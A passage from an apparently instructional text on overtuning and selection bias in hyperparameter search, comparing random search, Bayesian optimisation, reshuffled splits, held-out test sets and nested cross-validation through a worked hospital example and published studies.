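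To compare searches on different tasks, Schneider and colleagues divide the overtuning by the largest true improvement over the first configuration. In the example, the search gained 2 points and then lost 1, so the relative overtuning is 0.5. A value of 1 means that the search lost all its progress. They call values above 1 severe, because the final model is then worse than the first.

They computed this for seven published collections of tuning results, each with validation and test scores for every configuration. About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, and about 70% lost less than a tenth of their gains. About 10% had severe overtuning. One collection, built from small neural networks, showed almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the searches had some overtuning and more than 15% had severe overtuning.

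These shares leave out about 38.5% of the searches, in which no leading configuration improved the test score by more than 0.001 over the first. The exclusion is reasonable because dividing by a gain close to zero would give meaningless numbers. But it also removes every search in which the first configuration had the best test score of the leaders, so that any change of leader lowered the test score. The 10% therefore describes only searches where tuning could improve the test score by more than 0.001.

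### Which searches are most at risk

Schneider and colleagues studied what makes overtuning more likely, using 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each on ten two-class datasets. They fitted a statistical model whose baseline is an elastic net (a linear model with a penalty on large weights) tuned for accuracy on a single 80/20 split of 500 cases. At this baseline, the selected configuration's score was about 3.0 points too high (one point is 0.01 on the metric's scale), and its true accuracy was about 1.1 points below that of the best configuration tried. The table shows how each change from the baseline affects these figures.

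| Change from the baseline | Odds of overtuning | Gap between score and truth (points) | Loss from picking the wrong configuration (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC instead of accuracy | × 2.1 | +2.1 | +1.2 |
| Log loss instead of accuracy | × 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | × 3.8 | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | × 5.0 | +2.1 | +0.7 |
| Small neural network | × 3.3 | +1.7 | +1.2 |
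| 1,000 cases | × 0.76 | −1.3 | −0.5 |
| 5,000 cases | × 0.53 | −2.6 | −1.0 |
| Five random 80/20 splits | × 0.77 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | × 0.75 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | × 0.62 | −2.8 | −0.7 |

Log loss scores predicted probabilities and penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Overtuning was slightly more frequent with log loss than with accuracy, but when it occurred, it erased a much smaller share of the gains from tuning. Overtuning was also more frequent with AUC than with accuracy, and somewhat smaller relative to those gains when it occurred.

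The flexible learners had a higher risk of overtuning than the linear one, which fits the idea that a lucky score is more likely when the candidate models vary more. The ranking among the flexible learners is less settled. In two of the other collections, boosted trees were fairly robust and neural networks were more prone to overtuning. Tasks with more than two classes also tended to be less affected than two-class tasks. The odds of overtuning rose with the length of the search, but at a slowing rate.

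Under this model, the expected score for a hospital that tunes CatBoost for AUC on a single split with 500 records is about 7 points too high, or 0.07 of AUC (3.0 + 2.1 + 2.1). With 5,000 records, the expected excess is under 5 points. These estimates are rough because the model adds the effects and ignores interactions between them. For an elastic net with 5,000 cases and repeated cross-validation, it predicts a score 2.4 points too low, which is implausible. The model is more useful for ranking the risks than for correcting a particular score.

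### Lowering the noise at its source

Reducing the noise in validation scores shrinks the selection bias and improves the choice of hyperparameters, and the simplest way to do it is to use a larger validation set. Cawley and Talbot trained a classifier on a fixed set of 256 cases and chose its two hyperparameters with 100 different validation sets of 64 cases, then with 100 sets of 256. With 64 cases, the chosen settings produced models that ranged from badly underfitted to badly overfitted. With 256, the settings clustered around the true optimum, and the models' true errors varied less.

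Cross-validation makes a score less noisy by providing more validation cases from the same number of records. *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (Nagler, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) compares the variance of the score under different splitting methods for large samples. The variance from a single split that holds out 20% of the cases is 5 times that of five-fold cross-validation, and the variance from averaging five random 20% splits is 1.8 times that of cross-validation. The single split's standard error is therefore √5, or about 2.2, times as large as that of cross-validation.

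Repeating the cross-validation with new folds helped a little in the 14,400 searches, which used between 500 and 5,000 cases. Five repetitions cut the gap by 2.8 points, compared with 2.0 for one. In the same large-sample theory, repetition brings no further gain, since the first round already uses every case. The extra gain in the searches probably arises because the division into folds adds noise in small samples, and averaging over several divisions reduces it. Repetition can't remove the noise from having a limited sample of patients. It also requires many more training runs. A search over 500 configurations takes 500 runs with a single split, 2,500 with five-fold cross-validation and 12,500 with five repetitions.

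### Reshuffling the splits

Reshuffling means drawing a new random split for each configuration. Nagler and colleagues found that it often leads to better final models, and it takes no extra computation. Analysts normally score every configuration on the same split instead, because a shared validation set seems to make the comparison fair.

This happens because scores on a fixed split are correlated. Suppose the 200 patients in the hospital's validation half happen to suit models with deep decision trees. With a fixed split, every deep-tree configuration then looks good, and the search may choose one even though shallow trees are better. With a new split for each configuration, luck varies between configurations, so some shallow-tree configurations will get a favourable split, and one of them may win.

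Reshuffling can also do harm. If a fixed split mostly shifts all the scores by a similar amount, the comparison between them is already sound, and reshuffling adds noise to it. In 10,000 simulated searches for each setting, Nagler and colleagues found that reshuffling helped when many configurations were nearly as good as the best and similar configurations shared the noise only weakly. It hurt when the noise was strongly shared, and more readily when the optimum was sharp.

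Reshuffling lowers the correlation between configurations' scores more when their validation sets overlap less. When each split holds out 20% of the records, two validation sets share only about a fifth of their cases, and the correlation falls to a fifth of its former value. Cross-validation scores every configuration on all the records, so reshuffling the folds barely changes the correlation.

The experimental results were consistent with this. In random searches of 500 configurations on samples of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 cases, with AUC as the metric, reshuffling greatly improved the final models chosen with a single split. These models were often about as good as those chosen by ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which needs five times as many training runs. Reshuffling also helped with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to pick the next configuration. It made little difference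 to cross-validation. With log loss it rarely helped, and on small samples it usually made the final model worse. The theory assumes that small changes in the training data barely change the loss, which is often untrue of log loss.

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed these searches and found that, for a single split and AUC, reshuffling led to better models but less accurate validation scores. It lowered the odds of overtuning by about 23% and brought the winner's true AUC 0.006 closer to that of the best configuration tried, but it widened the gap between the winner's validation score and its true AUC by 0.055. Across all metrics and kinds of split, reshuffling made overtuning slightly more likely, so the benefit is specific to a single split with AUC.

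The wider gap follows from the formula for selection bias. In the hospital's search over 50 tied configurations, the scores had a correlation of 0.75 and the bias was 3.2 points. Two random halves of its 400 records share about half their patients, so reshuffling would cut the correlation to about 0.375. The noise specific to each configuration would then increase, and the bias would rise to 2.83 × √0.625 × 2.25, or 5.0 points. The lower correlation that raises the bias also gives good configurations more chances to win.

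Comparing validation scores across tuning methods therefore doesn't show which method produced the better model. An analyst who reshuffles can use the scores to choose a configuration, but has even more reason than usual to estimate its performance another way.

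## Searches that choose each trial from earlier results

The formulas for selection bias assume that the hospital would have tried the same configurations whatever the scores were. That is true of grid search and random search. Many other methods, and people who tune by hand, use earlier scores to decide what to try next. These searches often find a good model in fewer training runs, but their scores are harder to interpret because the validation data influence which configurations the hospital tries as well as which one it keeps.

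### How validation scores steer a search

A static search works through a list of configurations that the analyst fixed before seeing any score. Paraschakis, Castellani and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML*, count grid search and random search as static. Random search qualifies because it could draw all its configurations in advance. In a dynamic search, earlier scores determine which configurations the search tries next, which it drops or when it stops.

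In Bayesian optimisation, scores decide what to try next. After each trial, the method fits a surrogate, a quick statistical model that predicts the validation score of any untried configuration and attaches an uncertainty to the prediction. A formula then picks the most promising candidate. A popular one is expected improvement. If the lowest validation error so far is b, and the surrogate predicts an error of μ with a standard deviation of σ, then

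expected improvement = σ × (γ × Φ(γ) + φ(γ)), where γ = (b − μ) / σ

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. Suppose the hospital's best validation error is 20%. The surrogate predicts an error of 19.5% for one candidate, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and 21% for another, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The expected improvements are 0.54 and 0.76 points, so the search tries the second candidate, which has a higher predicted error but might turn out much better because its prediction is less certain. The surrogate is fitted only to validation scores, so if several deep-tree configurations happened to suit these 200 patients, it will predict low errors for other deep trees, and the search will try more of them.

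Successive halving uses validation scores to decide which configurations to drop during training. The hospital might train 16 neural networks for 5 passes through the data, then continue the best 8 to 10 passes, the best 4 to 20 and the best 2 to 40. This takes 200 passes in total, against 640 for training all 16 networks in full. *Hyperband* (2016) presents a method of this type that samples configurations at random and uses early results to allocate training time. The list of configurations does not change in response to the results, but which of them get a full-length score depends on the validation data.

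With early stopping, an analyst can stop training a model when its validation score no longer improves, or stop the whole search when the scores so far make further gains look unlikely.

Hand tuning can involve all of these decisions, usually without any record of them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe data analysis as "an inherently interactive and adaptive process", in which analysts tune parameters based on results they have already seen. Nobody can say afterwards what the analyst would have tried if the scores had been different.

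### A search in two stages

To see how feedback affects the scores, suppose the hospital tries ten configurations on its 200 validation patients, then tries ten neighbours of the winner with slightly different settings. Every configuration is truly 80% accurate, and the errors of the first ten are independent. As before, the first-stage winner scores 4.4 points too high on average.

The neighbours are similar models, so they make many of the same mistakes as the winner. If the errors in their scores have a correlation of 0.75 with the error in the winner's score and are otherwise independent, each neighbour scores 0.75 × 4.4 = 3.3 points too high on average. The best of all 20 configurations scores about 6.2 points too high. If the hospital had fixed 20 configurations in advance, the bias would have been 5.3 points with independent errors, and less with positively correlated ones.

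The change in where the bias comes from matters more than the extra 0.9 points. In a static search, the scores are right on average, and bias arises only when the analyst picks the highest one. Here, the second-stage scores average 83.3% and all 20 scores average 81.6% before anyone picks among them, so even a neighbour picked at random has an inflated score on average.

The list of configurations is also random, because it depends on the validation patients. Each of the ten first-stage configurations has ten neighbours, so the search could have run 110 configurations, but it ran only 20. With a different 200 patients, another configuration would probably have won the first stage, and the hospital would have run neighbours it never tried. It has stored predictions only for the configurations it ran, so the bootstrap corrections covered later are not justified here. Paraschakis and colleagues,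 who recommend one of these corrections, say it is unclear whether and how a dynamic search biases the result.

The general limit on the bias from the formula √(2 ln m) still holds, but m must be the number of configurations the search could have run. For 110 configurations the limit is 8.7 points, compared with 6.9 for 20. An analyst can count the possible configurations for two short stages, but not for 250 steps of Bayesian optimisation over dozens of hyperparameters.

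Sometimes even the number of trials depends on the data. Suppose the hospital tries configurations one at a time and stops as soon as one scores at least 85%. If all of them are truly 80% accurate and their errors are independent, each has about a 4% chance of reaching that score. The search then takes about 23 trials on average and always ends with a score at least 5 points too high. If it ends after three trials, subtracting the usual bias for three configurations, 2.4 points, removes less than half of the error.

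Successive halving is less of a problem here because it adds no configurations to the list. Its winner's score therefore can't be inflated by more than the most inflated score would have been if the hospital had trained all 16 networks in full. If the configurations perform equally well and their errors are independent, the bias is at most 5.0 points, which is the bias of a static search over 16. Dropping networks still leaves gaps in the stored predictions.

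### How bad feedback can get in principle

A search can use feedback much more thoroughly than the one in the two-stage example. Suppose the labels of 1,000 validation cases are coin flips, so no model's true accuracy can exceed 50%, and the hospital scores 100 models that guess at random. Each score has a standard error of 1.58 percentage points, and the best score is about 54%.

The hospital can get a much higher score from the same 100 results. It keeps the answers of each guesser that scored above 50% and flips all the answers of each guesser that scored below 50%, so each is now right on about 51.3% of the cases. The hospital then combines the guessers by majority vote. The number of correct votes on a case averages 51.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 5, so the majority is right about 60% of the time. On new patients, the vote is still right half the time.

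| Random guessers (k) | Score of the best one | Score of the majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.4% | 53.1% | 50% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 79% | 50% |

Picking the best guesser uses the 100 scores to make one choice among 100 models. The vote uses them to decide whether to keep or flip each guesser, so k guessers give 2ᵏ possible final models, or 2¹⁰⁰ here. The limit on the bias depends on the logarithm of the number of possible models, and the logarithm of 2ᵏ is proportional to k. With n validation cases, the excess therefore grows like √(log k / n) for the best guesser and √(k / n) for the vote. While k is much smaller than n, the vote's excess is about √(k / n) / π. Doubling the excess takes four times as many guessers for the vote, but roughly the fourth power of the original number for the best single guesser.

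Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, give √(k / n) as the worst-case rate of overfitting for any problem with two classes, and prove a smaller upper bound for problems with many classes. These results describe how misleading a sequence of k scores can be when someone deliberately exploits it. A hyperparameter search isn't designed to do this, and it can only choose among models that its settings can produce. Combining many tuned models with weights chosen on the validation data is closer to the majority vote.

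### Measuring the effect in Bayesian optimisation

Fregonara and colleagues measured a small inflation with random search, but they warn that Bayesian optimisation, *Hyperband* or manual tuning could produce a larger one. In *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025) compared random search with Bayesian optimisation on 64 datasets (29 binary classification, 19 multiclass and 16 regression). Each search tried 250 configurations, drawn from 17 classifiers or 15 regression methods and many preprocessing options, and they repeated every search 100 times with new random splits. For datasets with more than 3,000 rows, they trained on 1,000, validated on 500 and tested on the rest. They split smaller datasets 40/20/40 into training, validation and test sets.

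To separate adaptive overfitting from ordinary selection bias, they recorded every configuration's test score but hid it from the search. They took the configuration proposed at each step, whether or not it was the best so far, and averaged the gap between its validation and test scores over the 100 repetitions. If the search ignores earlier results, this average should be about zero at every step, because the configuration was not chosen for its score. If the gap grows as the search goes on, the search is moving towards configurations that suit its validation cases by chance.

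On the *adult* dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 a year, the gap stayed near zero for random search. For Bayesian optimisation it started near zero and reached about 0.8 points of accuracy by the last steps. After 250 trials, the winner's gap was 2.2 points for Bayesian optimisation and 1.4 for random search. These gaps are larger because they also include the effect of picking the best score. Replacing the single validation set with ten-fold cross-validation reduced the drift in the proposals to 0.5 points and the winner's gap to 1.3.

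To test for the drift on each dataset, they computed the rank correlation between the step number and the gap. They reported significant adaptive overfitting on 25 of the 29 two-class datasets, 16 of the 19 multiclass datasets and 3 of the 16 regression datasets.

Those counts depend on an unusually strict threshold. Schröder (2024), in a master's thesis with the same title, gives the cut-off for the 29 two-class datasets as 1.9 × 10⁻³⁸ and calls it a Bonferroni correction. A Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0017 for 29 tests, but the printed figure is 0.05 raised to the 29th power. Applying the usual correction to the p-values in the thesis changes the results, especially for regression.

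| Type of problem | Datasets | Positive correlation | Significant as reported | Significant with the usual correction | Median correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 29 | 29 | 25 | 28 | 0.18 |
| More than two classes | 19 | 19 | 16 | 19 | 0.10 |
| Regression | 16 | 15 | 3 | 14 | 0.04 |

The paper concludes that regression is highly resilient to adaptive overfitting. The recount suggests that regression does show the effect, but weakly. The p-values are also too small, whatever the threshold. A correlation of 0.18 can produce a p-value of 10⁻¹⁷⁸ only if the test treats all 25,000 configurations as independent, but configurations within one run of Bayesian optimisation depend on each other. Better evidence is that the correlation was positive on all 48 classification datasets, which would be extremely unlikely if feedback had no effect.

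### How much of the gap comes from feedback

Adaptive overfitting was widespread in these experiments but smaller than ordinary selection bias. The figures below are averages of the per-dataset results in Schröder's thesis, in points of accuracy.

| | Two classes | More than two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's gap, random search | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Winner's gap, Bayesian optimisation | 3.3 | 2.9 |
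| Lead of Bayesian optimisation on validation data | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Lead of Bayesian optimisation on test data | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Bayesian optimisation found better models than random search, but validation scores made its lead look three to four times as large as it was.

On one two-class dataset, the winning models were only about 50.5% accurate on the test data, so the labels were close to coin flips. The formula for 250 tied, independent configurations and 500 validation cases predicts a bias of 6.3 points. The gap was 5.8 points for random search and 6.2 for Bayesian optimisation. The majority vote of 250 random guessers would score about 21 points too high on 500 such cases, so Bayesian optimisation was far from the worst case.

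Schröder and colleagues also varied the validation set from 100 to 10,000 cases on four two-class datasets, with 1,000 training cases throughout. On *adult*, the winner's gap under Bayesian optimisation was 1.1 times the gap under random search when both used 100 validation cases, and 3.3 times when both used 5,000. They found similar results on the other three datasets and concluded that adaptive overfitting remains a concern with thousands of validation cases.

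Both gaps shrank as the validation set grew, but the ratio rose because the gap for random search shrank faster. Adaptive overfitting may not be the only reason for the difference. Random search mostly tries mediocre configurations. With 5,000 validation cases, few of them score close to the best one, so luck seldom decides the winner. Bayesian optimisation concentrates its trials around good settings and produces many near-ties, which is where ordinary selection bias is largest. The ratio therefore combines the effect of feedback with the effect of having more configurations that score close to the best. The correlation test avoids this problem because it is applied to each proposal before any selection.

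The paper reports that multiclass problems show significantly less adaptive overfitting than two-class ones, in line with the theory of Feldman and colleagues. The evidence is thin, since the comparison of correlations had a p-value of 0.03 and the thesis found no link between the correlation and the number of classes. Bayesian optimisation also added a larger extra gap to the winner's score on the multiclass datasets, 1.1 points against 0.5 on the two-class ones.

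### Larger gaps but smaller losses

Schneider and colleagues tested whether dynamic search also leads to worse choices. They compared random search with two implementations of Bayesian optimisation, HEBO and SMAC3, on their ten two-class datasets. Each search ran 250 trials with AUC as the metric. Schröder and colleagues also used SMAC3.

| Compared with random search | HEBO | SMAC3 |
|---|---|---|
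| Odds of any overtuning | × 1.09 | × 1.21 |
| Size of the overtuning, when present | × 0.74 | × 0.77 |
| Final gap between validation and test AUC | +0.002 | +0.004 |
| Loss from not picking the best configuration tried | −0.002 | no clear difference |

Bayesian optimisation overtuned slightly more often, but the resulting loss was about a quarter smaller. Its final gap was slightly larger, though for HEBO the difference was not statistically significant. Both differences are small compared with the effects described earlier for the learning algorithm and the number of cases.

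Schneider and colleagues suggest that the surrogate may smooth out some of the noise. It predicts from many scores, so the search is less likely to focus on one lucky configuration surrounded by poor ones than on a region of good ones. That would steer the search towards settings that perform well on new data.

But part of the advantage may come from how they measure overtuning. The measure is relative to the search's largest true gain, so a search that gains more scores better even if it loses the same amount. The loss in the last row compares the winner with the best configuration in the same search, so a search whose configurations all perform about equally well can't lose much, even if they are all mediocre. Schneider and colleagues say that searches following different paths have to be compared on the final test score. By that standard, the small gains in Schröder's thesis are more direct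 evidence that Bayesian optimisation finds better models.

So the two studies don't conflict. Suppose the hospital's earlier search, which ended at a validation accuracy of 84% and a true accuracy of 80% with 1 point of overtuning, was a random search. A Bayesian search might end at 86% and 81.5%, with no earlier leader having a higher true accuracy. The gap between validation and true accuracy would be larger, at 4.5 points instead of 4, but the search would have no overtuning and would produce a more accurate model.

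### Why one study found no link with the length of the search

Fabris and Freitas (2019), in *Analysing the Overfit of the auto-sklearn Automated Machine Learning Tool*, ran auto-sklearn once on each of 17 datasets, for 30 hours per dataset. The tool uses Bayesian optimisation and then combines several of the models it has tried. The final validation AUC was 0.026 higher than the test AUC on average, and 0.174 higher on the worst dataset. They found no significant correlation between this gap and the number of iterations, which seems to contradict Schröder and colleagues.

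Their test compares datasets with each other, while Schröder and colleagues compared early and late steps on the same dataset. The number of iterations ranged from 8 to 428 across datasets because large datasets take longer to train on. A dataset with many iterations may have a small gap because its classes are easy to tell apart. One dataset had 324 iterations, a gap of zero and a test AUC of 0.999.

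The test also had little power because it used only 17 datasets. Fabris and Freitas corrected for testing 12 correlations, so only a correlation of about 0.66 or more would have counted as significant. The published figures give a correlation of about 0.31, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.7, which is compatible with no link and with a fairly strong one.

Within individual runs on three datasets, they did see the validation AUC rise over the search while the test AUC fell, which they attribute to repeated use of the same validation set. With only one run per dataset, some of this could be chance. Schröder and colleagues needed their 100 repetitions to see the 0.8-point drift on *adult* clearly, because it is only about half the standard error of a single accuracy score on 500 cases.

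More recent results also suggest that the effect is modest. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) compares several search methods over 200 iterations. Validation and test performance improved together, though the gap between them was slightly larger for one method. No search overfitted enough to need stopping early.

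## Testing on data the search never used

A search can inflate a score only on data that influenced the search. If the hospital keeps some patients out of the search completely, the model's score on those patients is unbiased, no matter how many configurations the hospital tried or how it chose them. The hospital can set aside one group of patients permanently, or it can use nested cross-validation, which leaves each patient out of one complete run of the search.

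### A single test set

The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the records at random into a development set and a test set, before any analysis.
2. Run the whole search on the development set, with cross-validation or a validation set taken from it.
3. Freeze the winning model, along with everything it needs to make a prediction.
4. Score the frozen model on the test set once.
5. Compute the ordinary confidence interval from that score and the number of test patients.

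The preprocessing steps must be frozen along with the learned weights. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2024) describes a finished model as a chain of functions, with the preprocessing steps first and the learned model last. If the hospital fills in missing blood pressures with the average, it must store the development set's average and use it for both test patients and future patients. The cut-off that turns a risk score into a yes or no is also part of the model and must be frozen too.

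The ordinary interval is valid here because the model is fixed before it is scored on the test patients, who are a fresh sample. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of configurations. Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with a constructed example of 50 pipelines, all about 86% accurate, and 200 test cases. An analyst who picks the best of the 50 on the test cases reports 92.0% (interval 88.0% to 95.5%), while one who picks on development data and then scores the winner once on 200 untouched cases reports 86.0% (interval 81.0% to 90.5%).

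The second analyst can do this only once. If the hospital sees a disappointing test score, changes the model and tests again on the same patients, those patients have become validation data, and the hospital needs new patients for an unbiased test. Baygin and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when to open the test set and keeping a version history, so that others can check that nobody opened it earlier.

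### How much data to set aside

The hospital has 400 records, and every patient it reserves for testing is lost to the search.

| Patients set aside | Patients left for the search | 95% interval if the test accuracy is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 360 | 67.6% to 92.4% |
| 80 | 320 | 71.2% to 88.8% |
| 200 | 200 | 74.5% to 85.5% |

Testing on even half the data gives an interval 11 points wide. Estimating the accuracy to within 3 points takes about 680 test patients, more than the hospital has. With 20,000 patients, holding out a fifth would estimate the accuracy to within 1.2 points and leave 16,000 for the search. The number of test patients matters more than the percentage held out, so the usual advice to hold out 20% suits large datasets much better than small ones.

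Holding out test data also makes the model worse. In the earlier example, holding out 80 patients lowers its accuracy by about one percentage point. Holding out 200 also makes the search more likely to select a poor configuration, because the standard error of each cross-validated score grows by a factor of about 1.4.

The hospital can recover the lost accuracy by retraining the winning configuration on all 400 patients after the test. Baumann and Baumann (2014), in *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, point out that, strictly speaking, nobody has validated the retrained model. The hospital could instead use the tested model as is and give up the extra training data. On a small dataset, retraining usually makes more sense, and the test score then slightly underestimates the retrained model's performance.

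A single split can give a score that is too high or too low by chance, and a single test set needs more data than cross-validation does to reach the same precision. These are the main reasons to prefer nested cross-validation on small datasets.

### Nested cross-validation step by step

Ordinary cross-validation estimates how well a learning algorithm does on new cases. Varma and Simon observe that a search followed by a final training run is itself a learning algorithm, since it takes a dataset and returns one model. An analyst can therefore cross-validate the whole thing. With ten folds and 100 configurations, the hospital would proceed as follows:

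1. Divide the 400 patients into ten outer folds of 40 and set the first one aside.
2. Run the complete search on the other 360 patients. The inner loop cross-validates all 100 configurations on these patients and picks the one with the best average score.
3. Train the winning configuration on all 360 patients and score it on the 40 set aside.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with each of the other nine outer folds set aside in turn.
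5. Average the ten outer scores. This is the performance estimate.
6. Run the search once more on all 400 patients and train its winner on all of them. This is the model to use.

The best inner score is too high, like any best validation score from a search, but the hospital uses the inner scores only to choose a configuration. Every patient serves for both training and testing, but never in the same round, so no outer score comes from a model whose training or selection involved the patients being scored. The statistician Mervyn Stone proposed this nested procedure in the 1970s.

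The nested estimate of the error averaged 54.2% on Varma and Simon's simulated gene data with no signal, where tuning had made shrunken centroids look 12 points better than chance. In a second simulation, 10 of the 6,000 genes differed between the classes, and the nested estimate for a support vector machine was 35.3%, compared with a true error of 32.0%.

They attribute the remaining pessimism to training on 39 samples instead of 40. This can't explain the first result, because on data without signal the error is 50% for any amount of training data. A likelier cause is that their outer loop left out one sample at a time. Removing one of a class's 20 samples leaves 19 against 20, which biases the classifier towards the other class, the wrong answer for the removed sample. Larger outer folds with equal class proportions avoid the problem.

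### The number of training runs

Nested cross-validation is expensive. Suppose the hospital uses the nine remaining outer folds as the inner folds in each round. Scoring 100 configurations takes 9 × 100 training runs, and training the winner takes one more, for 901 per round and 9,010 over ten rounds. The final search on all the data takes 10 × 100 + 1 = 1,001. For K folds and C configurations, the total is

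K²C + K + 1

which is 10,011 here, against 1,001 for a search without nesting. If each run takes a minute, that is about seven days instead of 17 hours. The outer rounds don't depend on each other, so a hospital with eleven machines could still finish in 17 hours. An analyst who divides each outer training set afresh into ten inner folds needs 1,000 more runs. With five folds, the formula gives 2,506 runs against 501.

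If the list of configurations is fixed in advance, the hospital can avoid almost half of this work by reusing models. For example, it can use a model trained without folds 3 and 7 to score fold 7 when fold 3 is set aside, and to score fold 3 when fold 7 is set aside. It can also reuse the models from step 3 in the final search. There are 45 pairs of folds and 10 single folds to leave out, so training 100 configurations for each, plus the final model, takes 55 × 100 + 1 = 5,501 runs.

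### Searches that react to their scores

The outer score stays valid for Bayesian optimisation, successive halving, early stopping and any other dynamic search. Such a search may overfit to its validation patients, but in each round those patients come from the 360, and the 40 held-out patients do not affect which configurations it tries or when it stops. If adaptive overfitting leads the search to a bad configuration, the outer score reflects that configuration's poor performance. The score also stays valid if the search stops after 30 trials in one round and 80 in another.

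Nested cross-validation works only if the hospital reruns the entire search in every outer fold. Suppose it first ran Bayesian optimisation on all 400 patients, found that nearest neighbours did best with k = 7, and then ran nested cross-validation with k restricted to values from 5 to 9. Every outer patient would have influenced that range, so the outer scores would be too high. Carrying a surrogate model over from one outer round to the next would cause the same problem. Rerunning the search also loses most of the savings from shared models, since each round may try different configurations.

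An analyst cannot fairly repeat a search done by hand, because they remember the earlier results. Sauer and colleagues note that applied users often try different preprocessing options, such as ways of handling missing values, without realising that this is tuning, so their evaluation does not account for it. These users can include the options as configurations in the inner search. Otherwise they need a test set that was held back before they started experimenting, which works for any kind of search.

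### What the nested score describes

The nested score estimates the error of the procedure, here the average error of models that the search produces from about 360 patients. The delivered model comes from a separate search on all 400 and is never tested on held-out patients. Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues (2014) give an example in *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*. Two analysts tune the same classifier, one over three values of a hyperparameter and the other over seventeen, and both get the same value and so the same final model. Their nested scores will generally differ, because the two searches could have produced different values on other samples.

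The outer rounds often choose different configurations. Krstajic and colleagues showed that the choice can vary even when the data stay the same. They tuned partial least squares, a regression method whose hyperparameter is the number of components, by running ordinary cross-validation 50 times with different random folds. The chosen number ranged from 10 to 15 on 322 chemical compounds and from 34 to 60 on 4,126 compounds. Outer rounds also differ in their training patients, so their choices can vary more.

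The hospital should use the configuration that wins the final search in step 6, not one picked from the outer rounds by majority vote or best outer score. Nested cross-validation scored the search, which includes neither of those rules. If the outer rounds choose different configurations with similar scores, many settings are about equally good and the choice between them hardly matters. Differences between the outer scores are hard to interpret because each score comes from only 40 patients. Even if the true accuracy were 80% in every round, the ten scores would typically range from about 70% to 90% by chance.

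If the chosen configurations vary widely, the hospital can make the search more stable. Krstajic and colleagues repeat the inner cross-validation with new folds and choose the configuration with the lowest average loss, taking the simplest one in a tie. The hospital then has to run this repetition inside every outer fold, because it is part of the procedure.

### How nested cross-validation goes wrong

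The most common mistake is to do part of the modelling before the outer split. In another of Baygin and colleagues' constructed examples, with 60 cases, selecting features with all the labels before cross-validation gives an accuracy of 93.3%, while selecting them inside each fold gives 51.7%, about the same as guessing. Even a step that ignores the labels can leak information from the test folds. When they scaled 240 records from four differently calibrated batches using the averages of the whole dataset, accuracy was 88.3%, against 82.5% with averages from the training folds only. They deliberately made the batch differences large, so most datasets would show a smaller gap.

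An operation that treats each record separately, such as taking a logarithm, is safe inside or outside the loop. Any step that estimates a quantity from several records, such as an average for missing values, a scaling factor or a feature ranking, belongs inside it. Krstajic and colleagues make an exception for dropping variables that barely vary, though they acknowledge that this is disputed. *RobustModelMaker* (Barnard, 2026) presents a Python tool that enforces the rule by fitting the imputation, scaling, feature selection and tuning only on the training part of each outer fold.

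The outer score can also become optimistic in a less obvious way, when an analyst repeatedly uses it to revise the model. For example, an analyst might run nested cross-validation, get a disappointing score, add some features and run it again. After several rounds, the analyst has used the outer score to choose the design, so it has become a validation score.

Nested cross-validation can still give an optimistic score if analysts run it several times and report only the best run. Krstajic and colleagues repeated it 50 times with different folds to predict which of 79 compounds cross the blood–brain barrier. The error ranged from about 13% to 23% with the same data and search each time. They recommend reporting the average with the lowest and highest values. That range reflects only the choice of folds, so it is not a confidence interval. Even a fixed classifier with an 18% error on 79 compounds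 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 9.5% to 26.5%.

Reporting the best nested score among several algorithms is a similar mistake. If the hospital runs nested cross-validation separately for random forests, support vector machines and boosted trees and publishes the highest score, it has used the outer folds to choose an algorithm. It can avoid this by treating the algorithm as one more hyperparameter and letting the inner loop choose it.

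Random splits fail when records come in groups. If some patients appear several times in the hospital's data, a random split puts some of their records in training and others in the outer fold, and a flexible model can recognise the patient instead of the condition. Baygin and colleagues constructed three examples of how far the score can fall when each group is kept on one side of the split.

| Data | Random split | Whole groups held out |
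|---|---|---|
| 600 brain-wave segments from 30 people | 97.0% | 71.0% |
| 400 eye scans from 200 patients | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| 600 examinations from three centres | 93.0% | 89%, 80% and 61% |

The inner folds should usually keep each group together too, or the search will favour configurations that recognise individual people. For data collected over time, the hospital should train and tune on earlier patients and score on later ones, because the model will be used on future patients. Repeating a badly designed split many times gives a stable score that is still wrong.

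### Whether choosing a classifier needs nesting

*Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (Wainer and Cawley, 2018) argues that someone who only wants to pick a good algorithm can usually skip the outer loop. Cawley accepts that selection bias exists, having warned about it in a 2010 paper with Talbot.

They took 115 two-class datasets and split each in half six times. On one half, they tuned 12 algorithms and picked the best, once by ordinary five-fold score and once by nested score. Then they measured each pick's accuracy on the other half. The two methods picked the same algorithm in 62% of cases, and in 71% when the choice was only among random forests, support vector machines and boosted trees, their three strongest algorithms. On the 32 datasets with at least 2,000 records, these figures rose to 71% and 80%.

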